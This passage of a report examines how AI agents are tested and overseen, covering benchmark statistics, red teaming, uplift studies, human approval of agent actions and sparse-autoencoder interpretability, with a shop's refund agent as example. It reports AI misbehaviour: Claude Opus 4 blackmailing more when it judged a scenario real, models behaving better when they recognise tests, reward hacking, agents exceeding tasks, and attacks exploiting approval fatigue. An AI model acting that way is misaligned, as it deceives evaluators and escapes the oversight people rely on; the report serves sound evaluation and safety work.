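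The two-point gap is smaller than one standard error, so the test gives the shop little reason to prefer B. A 95% confidence interval for B's advantage runs from about −2.6 to +6.6 points. The shop would need about 1,640 emails for a two-point gap to equal two standard errors.

This calculation treats the two scores as independent. If both models answer the same emails, the shop can get a more precise comparison by counting the emails on which only one model succeeds. If B alone succeeds on eight and A alone on two, the standard error falls to about 1.0 point. If the counts are 18 and 12, it is 1.8 points. The averages are 90% and 92% in both cases, so a buyer who sees only those can't tell which standard error applies. Two equally good models that differed on ten emails would still split them at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

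According to Executive Gov, NIST recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors in its AI 800-2 draft. The draft also separates two sources of uncertainty: a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, and another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Asking each question ten times reduces only the first kind.

A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more detail. It distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. The shop cares about the wider range, since it will never receive the same 300 emails again. NIST used generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can account for some questions being harder than others, to analyse the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases this approach estimated uncertainty more precisely than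 current methods.

### Getting the same answer twice

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time, and a score from a single run can't show how often this happens.

Consistency matters most for agents, because they act on their answers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of agents built on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An agent often produced different outcomes when it repeated a task under identical conditions, and trivial changes in the wording of a request could make it fail. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary, and stronger models have appeared since.

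The comment also explains why two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in practice. Suppose both complete 90% of the shop's tasks. The first always fails on the same 10%, such as orders with two delivery addresses. If it attempts every task five times, it succeeds all five times on 90% of them. The second has a 10% chance of failing at any task on each attempt, so it succeeds all five times on only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of tasks. The shop can send the first agent's difficult orders to an employee, but it can't tell which of the second agent's replies to check.

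In its draft, NIST treats the number of trials per question as adjustable, with more trials reducing uncertainty but costing more. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to require repeated trials and suggested five runs per task. They also asked for the worst outcomes to be reported, because an average counts a badly formatted reply the same as an unauthorised purchase. The most common violations they found on a customer-service benchmark were incorrect charges and refunds.

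The Princeton researchers' argument is strong for agents that work without supervision. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful if an employee reviews its drafts, but the shop could hardly let it issue refunds alone. But five runs of every task may be a waste of money for a first comparison of ten models.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 1,000 emails and the agent never reveals another customer's data. If the agent leaks data with probability *p* on each email, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − *p*)^1000. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So at 95% confidence, the leak rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 leaks in a million emails.

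The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To reduce the limit to one leak in a million, the shop would need about three million tests without a leak. The limit also applies only to emails like those in the test, and an attacker will write different ones.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research differs from most other AI research because it has to show that harmful behavior is absent. A researcher can demonstrate an ability with a few good examples, but no finite set of tests can cover the unlimited ways people can use a general-purpose system. Navaie compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but doesn't propose that figure for AI because the field lacks the necessary data on past failures.

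Testing is still useful, but this is a good reason to distrust the word "safe" in a test report. A limit of 0.3% may be acceptable for awkward wording but not for leaked addresses. The shop can prevent leaks better by blocking the agent's access to other customers' records than by running another million tests.

### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Experiments on misaligned agents give reason to doubt this. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far more often when it wrote that the scenario was real. Training models against covert actions also made them more likely to recognise tests.

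Tests can understate how often an agent misbehaves if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a hypothetical agent misbehaves in 5% of real cases but in only 0.5% of cases it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate will be 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.4%, which is less than a third of the real rate. Running ten times as many tests would narrow the error bars around 1.4% without correcting the underestimate.

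Navaie suggests that an apparent pass may be evidence of deception. That holds only if deceptive models pass more often than well-behaved ones, which may be true of some tests but isn't true in general. A pass is evidence that a model doesn't misbehave openly, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that can recognize a test.

In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Keeping the data secret prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the answers in training, but the model could still recognise that it is being tested.

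### Testing the system in use

Unlike the developer, the shop can test the agent on its real work. For two weeks, the agent could draft a reply to every incoming email while employees continued to write and send their own, and the shop could then compare the two sets of replies. Because the emails are real, the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. The test also covers the whole system, including the shop's instructions, tools and order database, which a developer can't test together before release. Testing them together matters because a model's behaviour can change with its setting, as it did in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

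NIST's generative AI profile suggests evaluating systems in real-world scenarios, since controlled tests may miss some problems. It also warns against judging a system by narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal tests. NIST has since tried to develop better evaluations through a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which combines model testing, red teaming and field trials with real users (GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). In its ARIA report, NIST (2025) lists capturing measurement uncertainty among the parts still in development; uncertainty is much harder to estimate in a field trial than in a test on 300 emails with an answer key.

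NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft method for designing such assessments, with comments open until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives, chooses the concepts to measure and then plans "events" that produce data on them. The shop's two weeks of drafts could be one event, and the share of correct refunds could be one of the measurements. The method is flexible enough for almost any AI system, so two companies could both follow it and produce results that can't be compared.

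### Whether red teaming measures anything

A red team's main product is a list of failures. Teams often also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the system misbehave. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, point out that this rate describes a single session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it, so they suggest averaging over repeated sessions. They also warn against comparing applications by this rate alone, because it depends on whether the attacks suit the application. A banking chatbot, for instance, needs attacks related to banking.

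Critics can argue that red teaming does more to reassure people than to measure a system's safety. If a team finds nothing, the system may be strong, or the team may have been inexperienced, short of time or confined to the easy parts. The company that commissions the exercise usually chooses the team and the scope, and may decide what to publish. Customers may learn only that experts tested the product.

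Outside checks are also rare in the research itself. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is still only 27.8%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations.

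Red teams have a long record of finding faults that other tests missed. For example, when Nasr and colleagues retested injection defences, adaptive attackers got past filters that had done well against fixed attacks. Srivastava and colleagues describe a tool called ASTRAL, whose automatically generated tests revealed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets did. Another project built tests in Chinese and found weaknesses that English datasets had missed. Srivastava and colleagues also cite lessons from red teaming 100 generative AI products, including that automation widens coverage but people remain essential. They work for Infosys, a large IT services company, but they report the method's limits as well as its benefits.

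Red teaming has proved a good way to discover that a fault exists. One confirmed leak is enough for the shop to act on, whatever the leak rate. The critics are right that a clean report is weak evidence unless it also states who did the testing, how long they had and what access they were given.

A company can roughly estimate how many faults its testing has missed by hiring two teams that don't share their results. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 10 faults may be about half of the total, which would then be about 20. Together the teams found 16 different faults, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, but some are much harder, so more than four probably remain. Even so, a small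 overlap between the teams would be a useful sign that many faults remain.

NIST's profile includes several red-teaming actions, such as the leak test and regular checks of whether people can get around a system's safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA later told developers to test their security controls with both people and AI systems, in guidance published after a summer of incidents during tests. OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection recommends regular attack simulations. An organisation could satisfy most of this advice with a single afternoon of superficial testing.

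### Measuring how much a model helps an attacker

A benchmark can show that a model answers difficult questions about a dangerous subject well, but not whether its answers help anyone cause harm. The same information may be in a library, and the hard part may be getting equipment or materials. Uplift studies are designed to measure how much the model adds.

The strongest design is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers choose a safe substitute for part of a harmful task, then randomly give some participants access to the model while the others use ordinary resources such as a search engine. Randomisation makes it unlikely that one group is much more skilled than the other. Expert graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

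These studies are expensive, so they are often small. Suppose 15 of 50 people with the model complete the task (30%), compared with 10 of 50 without it (20%). The difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 8.6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −7 to +27 points. The developer could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant uplift, although the data are compatible with a model that more than doubles the success rate. The study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 20% to 30%.

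The result also depends on who takes part, since a model may help a novice much more than an expert. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about such problems and possible solutions. The solutions include shared libraries of standard tasks and versioned infrastructure for running studies that would make it easier to tell exactly which system participants used.

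NIST's guidance already included the idea of uplift in July 2024. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, tells developers to list who might misuse a model and for what. For each case, they should estimate how much the model would reduce the cost of the harm or increase its scale or effectiveness, compared with the other tools available to that person. They should also decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable.

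The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that this testing is difficult. Early benchmarks that are easy to run may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests don't confirm. Attackers may spend more time than evaluators can, and a fully realistic test could itself be dangerous or unethical. The institute also acknowledges that there were few effective ways to evaluate safeguards under real conditions. A second draft was open for comment until March 2025, according to the institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page.

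In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, NIST asked for comments by 22 February on the first draft of SP 2400-801, its separate document on uplift. NIST's draft on misuse, two years earlier, had told developers to estimate a difference, but the reliability of that estimate depends on the quality of the study behind it. The gap between the drafts suggests that a method can take two years to follow an idea.

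The shop has no reason to run an uplift study on its email agent. If it buys a very capable model, it can ask the developer how many people took part in its study, what the control group was allowed to use, and how wide the confidence interval was.

### What the frameworks ask for

The research suggests that four features make a test result more trustworthy. Each appears somewhere in the frameworks, but mostly as voluntary advice.

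| Feature | Where an organisation finds it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Error bars | NIST's AI 800-2 draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors | Voluntary |
| Repeated trials | The same draft treats the number of trials as a setting to choose | Voluntary |
| Testers who adapt | NIST and its partner agencies advise testing controls with people and AI systems | Voluntary |
| | The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models | Binding on developers |
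| Tests of the deployed system | NIST's generative AI profile suggests real-world evaluation, and the TEVV-Athlon draft offers a method | Voluntary |

The EU AI Act's term "adversarial" is weaker than "adaptive", because a developer could run a fixed list of known attacks and call the test adversarial. Research on injection defences shows how misleading such a test can be. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. This comes close to requiring statistics, but the provider chooses the threshold, and the EU has postponed this duty along with others.

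ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems, but lets it choose the methods and pass marks. An auditor could therefore accept the shop's 300 emails and 92% score without asking for a confidence interval, if the shop had followed its own procedure.

### Levels of adoption

For a finding about testing, the control is the test itself, so level 3 requires a check on whether the test works.

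| Finding | Framework | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in a benchmark can distort its scores | NIST AI 800-2 draft | 3 |
| Benchmark scores have statistical uncertainty | NIST AI 800-2 draft | 2 |
| A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time | NIST AI 800-2 draft | 2 |
| Deliberate attacks reveal failures that ordinary tests miss | NIST generative AI profile, EU AI Act | 2 |
| A model's danger depends on what it adds to other resources | NIST AI 800-1, first draft | 2 |
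| Isolated tests are a poor guide to the likelihood of real harm | NIST AI 800-1, first draft | 1 |
| A model may deceive its evaluators during a test | EU code of practice | 1 |

NIST advises evaluators to look for errors in a test before trusting its score. When Princeton University researchers removed tasks with wrong answer keys from a customer-service benchmark, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success, because the faulty keys had made correct, confident answers look overconfident.

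The EU code scores 1 on deception because it calls for developers to minimise the risk but gives them no way to show they have done so. Error bars were easier to adopt because statisticians had worked out the formulas long before language models existed. Nobody has an equally dependable method for telling whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, so framework writers who want to go beyond level 1 have little to copy.

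## Human review of AI decisions

Testing misses some failures, and most frameworks rely on a person to catch them. The shop could require an employee to approve each refund before its agent pays it. An auditor can easily verify this control from the approval screen and the log. But the log shows only that somebody clicked "approve", not whether that person would have noticed a fraudulent refund.

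Research supports giving people power over what AI systems do, but it gives much less support to the common practice of having one person approve a long series of actions that are nearly all harmless.

### What the frameworks require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the original proposal changed the timing of the duties but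 not their content. The shop's email agent is probably not high-risk, but a system that screened its job applicants would be.

ISO/IEC 42001 has no control devoted to human review. Its guidance on responsible use suggests having reviewers who check a system's output and can override it. NIST's generative AI profile suggests human moderation where models are known to perform poorly. It also advises organisations to "continually monitor and track the outcomes" of the ways people and AI work together, but does not specify which outcomes.

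*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, covers this subject in its ninth entry, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" (ASI09), which warns that confident, polished explanations can mislead people into approving harmful actions. The software developer Will Velida goes through OWASP's nine guidelines in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*. The first is to require "multi-step approval" or a human in the loop before risky actions, which relies on more approvals from people who already approve too readily. A later guideline addresses the problem more directly by recommending adjusting oversight to the risk, marking doubtful output with labels such as "low certainty", and training reviewers.

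### Approval before an action and supervision during it

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) draws the most detailed distinction between kinds of review in its framework for bank examiners, published on 4 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the two kinds. "Human-in-the-loop" means a person reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it or the system carries it out. "Human-on-the-loop" means a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

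In the shop, an employee in the loop would approve each refund before the money left the account. An employee on the loop would watch the agent pay refunds and stop it if something looked wrong. Customers wait if the first employee is slow, but the agent keeps paying refunds until the second one steps in. Supervision on the loop therefore suits actions that the shop can reverse after somebody notices a mistake.

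The OCC suggests choosing the level of human involvement according to the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how many actions it takes and whether they can be reversed. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, the agency transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant more direct oversight, which suggests approval in the higher tiers and supervision in the lower ones.

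This method is partly circular because risk helps determine how much human oversight a bank needs, and the amount of oversight helps determine the risk. A bank could add a reviewer, place the system in a lower tier and then relax other controls, even if the reviewer caught almost nothing. An examiner could prevent this by asking for evidence of what the reviewer catches.

The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The footnote gives about as much detail as an approval log would.

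### Why people defer to machines

Psychologists were studying overreliance on automation in aviation long before language models existed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without one. Those with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although the other instruments were correct and in plain view.

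In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed, but not the number of unreported events they missed. Making reviewers "aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 intends, may therefore reduce only the first kind of error. They also found that two-person crews made these errors as often as individuals. Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm an identification by certain biometric systems, but they must verify the match separately, which may make them more effective than the crews.

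In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify using flawed algorithms. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. None of the five frameworks states this requirement as directly.

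The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect size of −0.23, which is usually considered small. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

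The comparison is demanding because a person and an AI together have to beat whichever of them does better alone. People with AI did better on average than people alone. The experiments date from before mid-2023, so few resemble approving an agent's actions. But the pattern suggests that the shop should find out whether its employee recognises bad refunds better than the agent or an automated checker does.

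### Experiments on approving agents' actions

Companies that make AI agents rely heavily on user approval. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve individual actions. Only five of the 59 academic papers they reviewed covered this kind of control. A single request to reorganise some code could produce dozens of approval prompts.

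The usual result is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans for Claude Code, its programming agent, so that an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

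In Anthropic's more informative test, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier caught 937 (89%), according to Hyrax. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The catch rate must also be read alongside the number of false alarms, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. Still, the gap is very large. The 17% figure is perhaps the most important for framework writers, because it means that even fresh reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would not have fixed the problem.

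*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) helps explain why attentive people miss faults. Its 36 participants oversaw coding agents, ran tests and inspected the results. But they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A company would therefore learn little about its reviewers' performance by asking how confident they are.

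Other researchers are testing different ways to ask for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies actions that are harmless separately but harmful together, such as opening a customer list and then emailing a file to an outsider. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens, making 960 decisions in total. Two of the screens contained identical facts, but one listed them by time and the other organised them around the actions' combined effect. Comparing these two screens separates the effect of better organisation from the effect of more information, though with only 20 people per screen the study could reliably detect only large differences.

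*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares user approval of every action with automated review and with rules that users write in advance. Seven of the 18 actions in the experiment went beyond the assigned task. The automated reviewer allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. This removed almost half of the interruptions, but the user could still approve an action that went beyond the task. Such actions are also far less common in real work than in the experiment.

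### One harmful action in a thousand

Suppose a reviewer at the shop gets 200 requests a day to approve an action, and one in 1,000 of those actions is harmful. The reviewer will see one harmful action every five days on average. In an eight-hour day with no breaks or other duties, the reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each request.

If a shop's reviewer checks 1,000 AI actions a week and each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, approving everything would be the right decision 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who approved every action without reading it would have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of making no mistakes all week. If a harmful refund did get through, the shop might not discover it for months. The reviewer therefore gets almost no feedback that distinguishes careful work from careless work.

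Rarity also makes harmful actions harder to notice. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The shop's harmful actions are ten times rarer than that.

False alarms add to the problem. A reviewer who wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions will make about ten unnecessary stops for every harmful action, even if they catch every harmful one. Customers and colleagues will complain about the unnecessary stops, and the reviewer will learn to stop fewer actions.

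Over 250 working days, the shop would face about 50 harmful actions. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test, about 43 would get through. At 89%, five or six would. Neither rate is a forecast for the shop, because its refunds are not programming commands, but the number of harmful actions that get through depends heavily on the catch rate, which companies seldom measure.

### Ways to make review work better

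The shop can measure its catch rate by planting errors. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags to check whether screeners notice them. The shop could add two fake harmful refunds a day to the reviewer's queue and make sure no money moves if the reviewer approves them. After 20 working days it would have 40 results. If the reviewer caught 34, the catch rate would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. Waiting for 40 real harmful actions would take around 200 working days, and the shop might never learn of the ones the reviewer missed.

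Planted errors also raise the share of harmful-looking actions in the queue from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and they let the shop give the reviewer feedback. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that people who experienced failures of an automated aid during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, although some still followed wrong advice. The planted refunds have to resemble real fraud. If they all contain an obvious spelling mistake, the reviewer can catch them without recognizing fraud, and the results won't show how well the reviewer detects it.

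Companies can also limit how many actions each reviewer sees. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and shows that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated filter sends the reviewer only 20 of the 200 daily actions, and those 20 include 90% of the harmful ones. If the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions in this shorter queue, the company stops 72% of all harmful actions. A tired reviewer who saw all 200 and caught 30% of the harmful ones would stop far fewer, even though every action was reviewed.

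The research behind that argument models how reviewers tire and does not observe real people, so the shop can't use it to decide where to set the limit. The shop also needs a rule that the remaining actions wait once the reviewer reaches the limit. Otherwise, an attacker could flood the queue with harmless requests and get a harmful one through unseen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

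The Singapore Consensus also lists alternatives to approving one action at a time, such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting the agent while it works. Anthropic's usage data, reported by Hyrax, gives some support to reviewing plans, since Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. People seem to read plans more carefully, though many may have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger. An approved plan also has to keep applying while the agent works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends keeping an agent's boundaries in place when it changes its plan.

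*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee fast systems may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the output. If the shop's reviewer never handles complaints personally, they may eventually know less about refunds than the agent does. Rotating employees between reviewing and answering customers would be an easy precaution.

### Helping people judge work they cannot check

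These measures work only if a careful reviewer can recognise a bad action. As AI systems take on harder work, reviewers will often be unable to do so. Alignment researchers have therefore looked for ways for AI to help people judge work they could not check unaided, which they call scalable oversight.

One method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models defend opposing answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a person who knows less than either model picks the winner. The method depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when the two models are equally capable.

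Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the debating models could read and quote it. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for language model judges.

Later results were more mixed. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that weaker models acting as judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked, and the benefit on other tasks was inconsistent.

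Debate can often help the shop's reviewer, because the agent has read the full order history and the reviewer has not. One model could argue for a refund and another against it, each quoting the records. This would take too long for 200 actions a day but could be worthwhile for a few large ones. However, the experiments used questions with known answers, and a refund sometimes depends on what the shop wants, which the debaters may not know.

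A simpler method is to give the reviewer a model's criticism of the work. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code, and reported in 2024 that people who used it outperformed people without it 60% of the time. Its criticism also included some problems that didn't exist, so reviewers had to check that too.

None of the five frameworks uses debate. The advice in OWASP's ASI09 even conflicts with it, recommending that users get a plain-language summary of the risks and "not model-generated rationales". This is sensible when an agent explains its own actions, since it may give a convincing reason for a mistake. Debate consists entirely of explanations written by models, but it adds an opponent with a reason to expose the mistake. Framework writers may eventually have to distinguish debate from an agent's explanations of its own actions. For now, the evidence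 for debate comes mostly from reading tests, which is too narrow a basis for a requirement.

### Whether review only shifts the blame

Critics argue that human review protects companies more than it protects the people affected. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term refers to the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. If the shop's agent pays a fraudster, the log will record that an employee approved the refund, but not that the employee had 2.4 minutes to decide and could not see the order history.

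*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human review helps only if the reviewer can see independently what the agent is doing, and many approval screens do not allow this. There is still a good case for fixing the review instead of abolishing it.

People often know things the system does not. Wang and colleagues argue that some requests are ambiguous in ways no model can resolve, because only the user has the missing information. They cite an experiment in which agents that could ask the user questions completed up to 74% more of their tasks than agents that could not. A manager at the shop may know that a supplier has just recalled a product, which makes a sudden run of refunds legitimate.

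Supervision has also prevented harm in experiments. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example into agreeing to something they did not want. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They did this mostly by being cautious, often ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to read all the terms and conditions. However, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions as a result.

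Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports holding reviewers responsible, provided they have the time, information and authority to do the job.

Wang and colleagues also treat the popularity of approval among agent companies as evidence that it works. This argument is weaker, since companies may have chosen approval because it is easy to build and moves responsibility to the user. Anthropic also stopped using it as the default on most of its plans four months after Wang and colleagues made their count.

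The objection about blame is much weaker if the company measures how often its reviewer catches planted errors. A company that knows the rate is 14% can hardly blame the reviewer for missing a real error. It would have to redesign the review, add an automated check or stop letting the agent issue refunds.

### Levels of adoption

| Framework | People can check or stop the system | Reviewers tire and defer to the machine | AI can help people judge work they cannot check |
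|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST generative AI profile | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OWASP ASI09 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OCC framework | At least 2 | At least 1 | 0 |

Article 14 gets a 1 for automation bias because a provider could meet the duty to keep people "aware" with a paragraph in the manual. NIST gets a 2 because an organisation could follow its advice to track outcomes and document the results. OWASP also gets a 2 because warning labels and adjustable oversight are specific safeguards. The OCC lists the volume of actions among the factors that determine human involvement, which at least recognises that a reviewer's capacity is limited. The OCC's "assurance" pillar also covers evidence that controls continue to work, but this advice is too general to count as a test of the reviewer.

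Level 3 would require that test, which would be cheaper than most tests of AI models. The shop could complete its first one in a month, using its 40 planted refunds.

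## Research on the inner workings of models

An employee who has to approve a refund will want to know why the agent proposed it. The agent may answer that the parcel arrived broken, but this answer is more text from the same model and may not describe what led to the proposal.

Framework writers and AI safety researchers both use "interpretability" for attempts to find out why a model gave an answer, but they mostly mean different things. Framework writers usually mean an explanation for a user, a customer or a regulator, while researchers mean working out what a network computes between its input and its output. A customer who was refused a refund wants the explanation and would learn nothing from the model's internal numbers. A developer checking for misalignment needs the internal evidence, because a misaligned model could give a clear and relevant explanation that is false.

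### From activations to features

When a model processes an email, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. Anyone with the weights can record these lists, but they are hard to interpret because a single number may rise for several unrelated subjects.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the usual explanation, which researchers call the superposition hypothesis. A model represents more concepts than it has numbers in the list, so it gives each concept a pattern across the whole list. Researchers call these patterns features. The activations are then a sum:

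*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *f* is a feature's pattern, and each *a* is that feature's strength, which is zero for most of the thousands of features at any moment. For an angry email about a refund, *x* might be roughly 2 × "refund" + 1.5 × "anger".

Nobody knows the patterns in advance. To find them, researchers train a separate network called a sparse autoencoder:

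1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens.
2. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, converts each list into a much longer one that consists almost entirely of zeros. For Gemma-2-2B, the longer list had 73,728 entries, of which only 80 to 320 were active at a time.
3. The second half, the decoder, has a pattern for each entry. It adds up the patterns of the active entries to rebuild the original activations.
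4. Training adjusts both halves to reduce ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations *x̂*. The second is the total strength of the active entries *z*, and *λ* sets how heavily it counts. Some designs limit the number of active entries directly instead.
5. Researchers, or a language model working for them, read the passages that activate an entry most strongly and give it a label, such as "refund requests".

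A feature's label describes when the feature is active, but the model may not use the feature for anything. To find out, researchers set the feature to zero or strengthen it, then compare the model's reply with the one it gives without the change. If suppressing the "refund requests" feature stops the agent offering refunds and leaves its other answers intact, the feature probably influences that behaviour. Researchers should also try an equally large change in a random direction, since any large change can alter what a model writes.

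### Tests of sparse autoencoders

The linear probe is a simple alternative to sparse autoencoders. Researchers label examples, such as emails that do or do not ask for a refund, and fit a formula that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the model's activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on autoencoder features with five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They simulated a practitioner who picks whichever standard method does best on a validation set, then added the autoencoder probes to the choices. The practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. The autoencoder probes also gave no overall advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one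 of the eight features that best separated the examples had a label about scientific experiments.

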